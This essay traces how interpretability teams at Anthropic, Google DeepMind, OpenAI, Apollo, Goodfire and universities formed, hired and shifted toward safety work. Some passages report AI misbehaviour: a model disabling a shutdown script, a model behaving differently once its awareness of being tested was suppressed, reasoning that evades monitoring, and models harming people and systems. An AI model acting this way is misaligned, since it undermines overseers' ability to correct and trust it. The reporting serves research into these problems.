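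Each subteam needed people who could lead its engineering, research, projects and staff. Anthropic thought this was too much for one person as the teams grew, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager. By default, the technical lead set the scientific direction, and the manager handled project plans, careers and recruitment. Other arrangements were possible, and some had already worked.

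Candidates for the manager's job needed at least two years of management experience and a willingness to learn about the research. A year of technical work was an advantage, though not required. Hiring a separate manager let scientists lead research without becoming full-time managers. But a manager with little technical background may struggle to tell whether a project is late because it is badly run or because the problem is hard.

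Anthropic later wanted managers with more technical knowledge. By January 2026 it asked for a background in machine learning or a related technical field, and required managers to maintain a deep understanding of the team's work. Managers still worked with a research lead, but they now helped set direction and turn ideas into goals. The company did not explain the change. It may have found the two jobs harder to separate than it had hoped, or had more technical applicants to choose from.

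### More people and more projects

The team divided into subteams after it grew. In January 2024, Anthropic wrote that the larger team could pursue a wider range of directions and would concentrate on three areas. These probably correspond to the three subteams, since the notes published with the plan include work relevant to each.

To study attention, Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly built a toy model in which two attention heads had to do the work of five. The five artificial features formed a pattern much like the shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To study circuits, the team was testing networks that predicted a language model's activations at one point from those at an earlier point. These looked likely to make it easier to follow a computation from one layer to the next than it was with sparse autoencoders.

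The wider range still seems to have depended on a few people. Nine people wrote the seven main research notes in the January update, and Jermyn was an author of six. By April the team seemed to be specialising more. The notes on training autoencoders and on choosing their size shared four authors (Conerly, Adly Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Henighan), and Jermyn wasn't on either. But authorship of short notes is only a rough guide to who did what.

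Meanwhile, Olah and Jermyn were starting a smaller working group to look for model designs that were easier to understand. Some standard parts of a transformer make it harder to interpret, including layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. The team had spent years trying to work around it. The group's members would belong to both the interpretability and pretraining teams. Such a project only makes sense inside a company that trains its own large models, and even there the interpretability team needed help from the people who trained them. The collaboration was still running when Anthropic advertised for scientists about two years later.

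This is somewhat at odds with the company's preference for "big science", in which one cohesive team works on a few large projects. The paper on Claude 3 Sonnet had 26 authors, more than the whole interpretability team at the time, so the division was probably looser in practice than the three names suggest.

### The move towards safety work

By late 2026 the team's main purpose had changed. On its team page that November, Anthropic contrasted early work on mapping models' internal mechanisms with a growing effort to apply its methods to real models. Jack Lindsey (2026) dated the change to the past year in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly wanted to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts, but it now gave more weight to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models' thinking at other levels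 of detail.

Lindsey gave practical reasons. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models had also taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why. That may require using interpretability to learn what a model represented internally when it acted.

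The change in purpose is well documented, but the team page and the job advertisements don't connect it with any hires, departures or transfers. The scientist advertisement online by January 2026 already described frequent work with the company's alignment and societal-impacts teams, so at least some of the cooperation began before most of the change. The hiring criteria don't suggest that Anthropic wanted a new kind of scientist, although an advertisement from the start of the year can't show whom it hired afterwards.

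One difference is that people in the Anthropic Fellows Program now contribute to the team's work. The team's regular updates from June and October 2026 each consist of a single project from the programme. The June update presents the turn-averaging autoencoder. Kola Ayonrinde led the October project, with Lindsey as co-author. It improved a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

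Fellows let a team take on more projects without adding permanent staff, so headcount is a poorer measure of its capacity than it was in 2024. The updates don't show what share of the team's work the fellows did, because the team published its larger papers separately.

### What may have limited growth

The team may have grown slowly at first because it lacked promising methods. Until it could separate overlapping features, it had little reason to hire engineers to do so on a large scale. The advertisement for engineers, which cited the October 2023 results as a turning point, supports this explanation for the growth planned in 2024. The explanation fits 2023 less well, because Anthropic was already hiring scientists in July, when it still described superposition as an unsolved problem, and at least one of that year's recruits had arrived in March. Unpublished results may have encouraged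 the team, but it was also hiring people to find a method.

A shortage of experienced colleagues seems more likely to have limited hiring in 2023. Ten people joined the team that year. If they all stayed, at most seven of the members counted in April 2024 had been there before them, so each experienced member would have had an average of at least 1.4 newcomers to help, on top of their own research. Anthropic said it slowed hiring because the team needed to settle, and no other limit on hiring has such direct evidence from the time.

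A lack of managers could also slow hiring, because Anthropic expected them to run recruitment as well as support existing staff. The company was still advertising for managers in early 2024. By January 2026 the team had no open management positions but was still recruiting engineers and scientists, which suggests that management was no longer the main constraint.

It is harder to tell whether there were enough candidates. The field was tiny in 2024, and Anthropic already employed about a third of it, so the company could not have grown much by hiring only from other interpretability groups. Being open to candidates from every science was a sensible response. The later preference for San Francisco suggests there were enough scientists, since a company short of them would have had a reason to stay flexible about location. Engineers may have been scarcer, since Anthropic called engineering a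 bottleneck in 2026.

Computing power limited how many features the team could find in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it may not have limited how many people the team hired. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the number of researchers would halve each person's share, which is a reason to hire fewer people. But a team short of chips could also use more people to find methods that need less computing power or to study small models. Anthropic hasn't published the team's computing budget, so outsiders can only guess how it affected hiring.

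By late 2026 Anthropic was also inviting professors, technical founders and senior engineers to spend six weeks to six months as residents doing AI research, with no background in machine learning required (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that as models improve, the most valuable skills in AI research are increasingly framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often have these skills already. Residents could work on interpretability or on other AI safety research across the company. Pay was equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly twice the rate for fellows.

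Nanda doubts whether research taste carries over between fields, which is a reason for caution. The residency partly allows for this by giving participants a mentor, time to study and problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. This means residents still need time from experienced researchers, and a shortage of such researchers probably limited the team in 2023.

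## How teams formed at other laboratories, start-ups and universities

Other employers were even shorter of experienced researchers in 2023 than Anthropic was. In an interview that year, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda estimated that the whole field had 30 to 50 people. Anyone starting a team could train newcomers, which takes months and a lot of a mentor's time, or hire people already doing this work elsewhere.

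An employer that hires an existing group can expect results sooner, because the members already know the methods and have worked together. But a new team formed by people leaving another organisation does not increase the number of researchers in the field.

### Google DeepMind

Tom McGrath, who solved the toy model of two features exactly, was at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, according to MATS's *Thomas McGrath*. He studied the insides of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and later of language models. One of his projects described the Hydra effect, in which a later layer partly makes up for an earlier one that researchers have removed. If a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 7 extra points when the first is removed, the score falls by only 3. The ablation therefore makes the first layer look much less important than it was.

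In May 2022 DeepMind was recruiting for its alignment team and listed interpretability tools for large language models, "along similar lines as Anthropic's work", among the possible projects. It had a language-model interpretability team by February 2023, when Nanda was introduced on AXRP as about to join it. Nobody has published the date the team formed. It may have been in the nine months between, though a few people could have been doing the work before the team had a name.

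Nanda nearly went into finance but did internships instead, including one at DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that he returned to DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda gradually took over without knowing whether he would be good at it. He attributes his rise mostly to luck and timing, since people in a tiny, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced.

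Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team began publishing collections of short notes in April 2024. Nanda (2024) credited the idea to Anthropic's monthly updates in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. That summer, about 18 months after Nanda arrived, the team released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, so outsiders did not have to train their own.

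One of the team's updates, listed on Lewis Smith's author page, has eight authors. This is at best a rough guide to the team's size, because one of them, Rohin Shah, was responsible for safety research well beyond interpretability.

### DeepMind's change of direction

Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift over the previous year towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. According to MATS, Nanda's pessimism about the ambitious version of the field had been growing since mid-2024, around the time of Gemma Scope.

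Much of the argument rests on the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up a large part of its time in 2024. The team judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. The designs improved on this measure, but nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what a somewhat better autoencoder would let a researcher do.

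The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

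The team's new rule is to choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show real progress towards a safety goal, and then try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that autoencoder features did no better at this than the simple vector, despite years of work on them.

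In another case, the team read the model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of mathematics problems on a computer, and had been warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The reasoning was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told the model that the shutdown did, it always complied.

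Some readers objected. One argued that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its likely uses, and that people who demand such justifications will steer away from deep discoveries. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes in small steps. The team partly agrees with the objection, admits that its members disagree, and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity. But it claims that too many already do, because they enjoy it. That is hard to test, but the autoencoder work is a fair example, since many able people spent a year improving a number without learning how much it mattered.

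The change also makes it harder to count the people in the field. The team says its new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter, so a count could exclude a dozen people whose jobs haven't changed. Google DeepMind also formed a separate subteam for applied interpretability, to make models safer in everyday use by monitoring or changing their internals, and looked for recruits with experience in machine-learning engineering.

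### OpenAI after the departures

OpenAI lost Olah and several colleagues in December 2020, but Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata stayed, so the company did not have to rebuild its team from nothing, though it isn't clear when that work began. In May 2023, both men contributed to a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the more than 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real values. Most explanations scored badly, as one would expect from superposition. Researchers now use the method to label autoencoder features.

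The group's larger result was *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published in June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its biggest autoencoder had 16 million features and ran on GPT-4's activations. Leo Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the k most active features for each input, setting the rest to zero. In the earlier example with three neurons and four features, setting k to 2 would keep feature A at 5 and feature B at 2. Nothing in the loss would reduce those values, so the method avoids shrinkage.

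More people then left OpenAI. By January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed Jeff Wu, who had worked on both projects, at Anthropic. William Saunders, another former member of the group, was at METR, which evaluates AI models.

Those who remained took a different approach from DeepMind's. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues presented small language models trained so that nearly all their weights were zero. If 1,000 neurons feed another 1,000, a million weights connect them. If only one in a thousand of those weights can be nonzero, each receiving neuron has one input on average, which a person can follow. The researchers found compact circuits in these models for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code.

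Such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a commercial chatbot this way. The work is still an attempt at the complete explanations that DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing. It seems good that two large companies disagreed, since so little is known about which approach will work.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch in London on 29 May 2023, with a plan to detect deception in AI models using both behavioural tests and interpretability. In a longer version of the announcement, Apollo Research said it was starting with "an unusually large team" and expected this to work because many members had worked together before.

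Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022 while at Conjecture, a London start-up. All three were among the starting members of Apollo Research, although Millidge soon left for another opportunity. Braun describes his work at Conjecture as mostly mechanistic interpretability on his *About me* page. Sharkey became Apollo's chief strategy officer under Marius Hobbhahn, a machine-learning researcher. By August, according to Apollo, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq were leading the interpretability work with Sharkey's guidance.

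Apollo Research grew from 7 full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, across all its research areas. Apollo Research (2024) reported that new employees could usually contribute to its main projects within a week or two. This is much shorter than the ramp-up time of a MATS fellow, but helping with a project that others have designed is easier than producing a result of one's own.

A lack of money limited Apollo more than a lack of people did. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480. Apollo's appeal for further donations, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the full cost of a technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. At that cost, the whole grant would pay for six to ten people for one year. Apollo's leaders spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected, and lost some strong candidates to industry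 because they couldn't match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough.

Apollo's interpretability team had published three papers of its own by its first anniversary. In one, Braun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in a new way, to leave the model's final output unchanged. Ordinary autoencoders also reconstruct details that don't affect what the model does next, and the new method was meant to reserve features for what the model uses.

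The other two papers set out a new theory and a method based on it, which aimed to describe activations so that each feature interacts with as few others as possible. The results were mostly negative. Apollo thought it had moved to large models before the method worked reliably on toy ones, and had attempted too much at once by inventing a whole framework in about nine months. It had also kept its interpretability research private for the first six months, for fear of helping companies build more powerful AI, and found that the lack of outside criticism did more harm than expected.

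Meanwhile, Sharkey supervised several projects by MATS scholars. One became the study of sparse autoencoders that Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released in September 2023, less than four months after Apollo opened and shortly before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. It could be counted as Apollo's first major result, but most of the people who produced it weren't on Apollo's staff.

### Goodfire

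Contrary Research dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024 and names Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath as its founders. According to the *Goodfire* page published by SPC, one of its investors, Ho had started RippleMatch, a recruitment company that used AI, and Balsam had been its founding engineer and head of AI. McGrath brought the research experience. In December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, a service that lets programmers find features in a language model and turn them up or down. The following month, it published open autoencoders for two Llama models.

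Goodfire moved quickly, but the methods it used already existed. It had to build good software around sparse autoencoders, whereas Anthropic's team had first spent years looking for a way to separate features.

Goodfire hired heavily from older teams. Its company page lists among its staff founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir. A recruitment page puts the best-known employers first, but individual careers support the claim. McGrath came from DeepMind. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with five others, was writing for the company by May 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*.

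Goodfire also took over a line of research from Apollo. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo published a method for splitting a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts that each do one job. A second version followed in June, and by May 2026 Sharkey's list of posts included a version for language models, hosted on Goodfire's website. MATS credits the first two versions to his team at Goodfire, although the first began at Apollo. The team seems to have continued much the same programme after changing employers, as it had when it left Conjecture.

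Apollo could do little to stop this. Goodfire's *Our Series B* announced a $150 million round, nearly 100 times Apollo's start-up grant, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors expect a profit, and Apollo had worried in 2023 that selling interpretability tools would distort its priorities. But the difference in resources was hard for researchers choosing between jobs to ignore.

### Timaeus and Simplex

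Timaeus, a smaller organisation, grew out of singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different settings of the weights give nearly the same behaviour. Jesse Hoogland, one of the organisation's founders, studied physics, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet supplied much of its theory.

The theory measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted error falls. If a network has a single weight w and its error is w², the range shrinks a hundredfold when the permitted error falls by a factor of 10,000. If the error is w⁴, the range shrinks only tenfold, because the error curve is flatter around its minimum at w = 0. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this rate and is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Flatter solutions have a lower λ and count as simpler.

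With n training examples, the theory favours whichever solution has the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 2, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 6. The solution with the lower score is preferred. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 34 and the complicated one 51, so the simple one is preferred. With 10,000 examples, they score 218 and 155, so the complicated one is preferred. The preferred solution changes abruptly in between, which is a phase change like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

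Timaeus's researchers started with that toy model. In a project update on the funding site Manifund, Hoogland lists a 2023 paper on its phase transitions and a 2024 paper that looked for similar stages in small language models as they learned to continue repeated patterns. By then he was confident that the approach helped explain networks, but he thought it now had to help with alignment too. That was a fair judgement, and DeepMind's team later wrote something similar about its own work.

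Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex. Their best-known experiment, from 2024, used text produced by an artificial process with three hidden states. Someone reading the text can work out the probability that the process is in each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each set of them can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form an intricate repeating pattern. Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol, and found that a linear map from its activations recovered the same pattern.

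The researchers knew from the theory exactly what to look for, which is rare in interpretability experiments. But they knew the hidden process because they had designed it, and nobody can write down the process behind ordinary English.

Both organisations brought new people into the field instead of moving existing researchers around. Their formation times are hard to interpret because the founders began their research before either organisation had many staff.

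### Northeastern and MIT

David Bau worked as a software engineer for about two decades, at Microsoft and Google among other places, before he returned to research. In 2022, by then at Northeastern University in Boston, he and colleagues including Kevin Meng traced where a language model stores simple facts and edited them. After one edit, the model behaved as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. His engineering experience shows in what the group built next, NNsight and its shared service for large models. University groups seldom have the people or patience to maintain this kind of infrastructure.

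Max Tegmark was a well-known cosmologist at MIT before he turned to machine learning. In 2022 his group published a theory of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. The group drew a diagram of the conditions under which a network memorises, generalises or fails to learn, much as physicists do for the states of a material. Tegmark already had a laboratory and students, so his interpretability team has no clear starting date.

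University groups grow slowly because they admit doctoral students once a year. American programmes generally take applications around December for students who start the following September, so a professor who wins a grant in January has just missed the deadline and must wait 20 months for new students. A doctorate then takes about five years. If the professor admits two students a year, the group reaches ten in the fifth year and then stops growing, because two leave each year as two arrive. Such a group would need four years to add eight people, which Apollo did in eight months.

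Postdoctoral researchers and engineers can join at any time if there is money for them, but grants take months to apply for, cover a fixed period and often specify the work in advance. Bau's group was unusual in winning a US National Science Foundation grant for its shared service. The grant pays for engineers as well as students.

Academics also can't examine the internals of Claude or GPT-4 unless Anthropic or OpenAI gives them access. They can download open models, but few groups can afford the hardware for the largest ones. Northeastern's shared service addresses this problem.

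In 2023 Nanda thought access to a company's own models and computers mattered much less for mechanistic interpretability than for some other kinds of safety research, and his team did most of its work on open models. Access matters more now. The test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was possible only inside Anthropic. But the simple methods that DeepMind's team now prefers need little computing, which is partly why it recommends them to outsiders.

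Slow growth has some advantages. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, while a doctoral student with five years of funding can work on a hard question for much longer. The student's supervisor also has time to teach judgement that can't be taught in a three-month fellowship.

### The field in January 2025 and afterwards

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a useful picture of how far the work had spread by January 2025. Its first 25 authors come from 15 institutions:

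| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| MIT | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Northeastern University | 2 |
| Harvard University | 1 |
| King's College London and Imperial College London | 1 |
| Seven other organisations, with one author each | 7 |
| Total | 25 |

Seven of the 25 authors were at universities. Apollo has the most names because Sharkey and his colleague Bilal Chughtai led the project, so the list reflects whom they knew more than the size of each employer. One of the three MIT authors, Stephen Casper, who criticized Anthropic's autoencoder papers, worked in a different laboratory from Tegmark's. Even so, five years earlier it would have been very hard to fill a list like this from more than one or two institutions.

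At least three of the six Apollo authors had left the company by early 2026. Sharkey was at Goodfire. Chughtai's page at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Bilal Chughtai*, now lists his employer as Google DeepMind. Stefan Heimersheim, the former astronomer, went first to FAR.AI and then, after February 2026, to DeepMind, according to *Stefan Heimersheim*.

Apollo's plans had also changed. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) still covered its interpretability work, along with tests it had run on a new OpenAI model before release. Apollo Research (2026) emphasized both research into AI risks and products for monitoring AI agents that write code. It isn't clear whether the change in plans led the researchers to leave or resulted from their departure.

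Universities lost people to companies in the same period. Ching Fang moved from Harvard to Goodfire, whose staff also included professors on leave from universities. A department that loses a professor may lose the only person able to supervise its interpretability students, although some of those on leave may return. No source gives a total for these moves, and new graduates have always gone into industry, so it is hard to say how much of this movement was a loss to universities and how much was the normal result of training students.

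### Formation times compared

The table gives the date each team started, where there is one, and its first major result. Which result counts as major is a matter of judgement. The results also differ a good deal, since Goodfire's was a product built on known methods, while Apollo tried to invent new ones. Apollo took about as long as Anthropic to reach its first major result, even though it started with a ready-made group, partly because it chose not to publish for six months.

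| Team | Start | First major result | Time between | Drawn from an existing interpretability team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, December 2021 | 11 months | Partly, from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown, but before February 2023 | Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Unknown; about 18 months from Nanda's arrival | Unknown |
| OpenAI, rebuilt group | Unknown | Automatic explanations of neurons, May 2023 | Unknown; 29 months from the departures | Partly, from its own 2020 team |
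| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Three papers by May 2024 | At most 12 months | Yes, from Conjecture |
| Goodfire | June 2024 | Ember, December 2024 | 6 months | Partly, from DeepMind and OpenAI, and later Apollo |
| Timaeus | 2023, month unknown | Phase transitions in the toy model, 2023 | Under 12 months | No |
| Simplex | Unknown | Beliefs in a transformer's activations, 2024 | Unknown | No |
| Bau's group, Northeastern | Unknown | Locating and editing facts, 2022 | Unknown | No |
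| Tegmark's group, MIT | Unknown | Theory of grokking, 2022 | Unknown | No |
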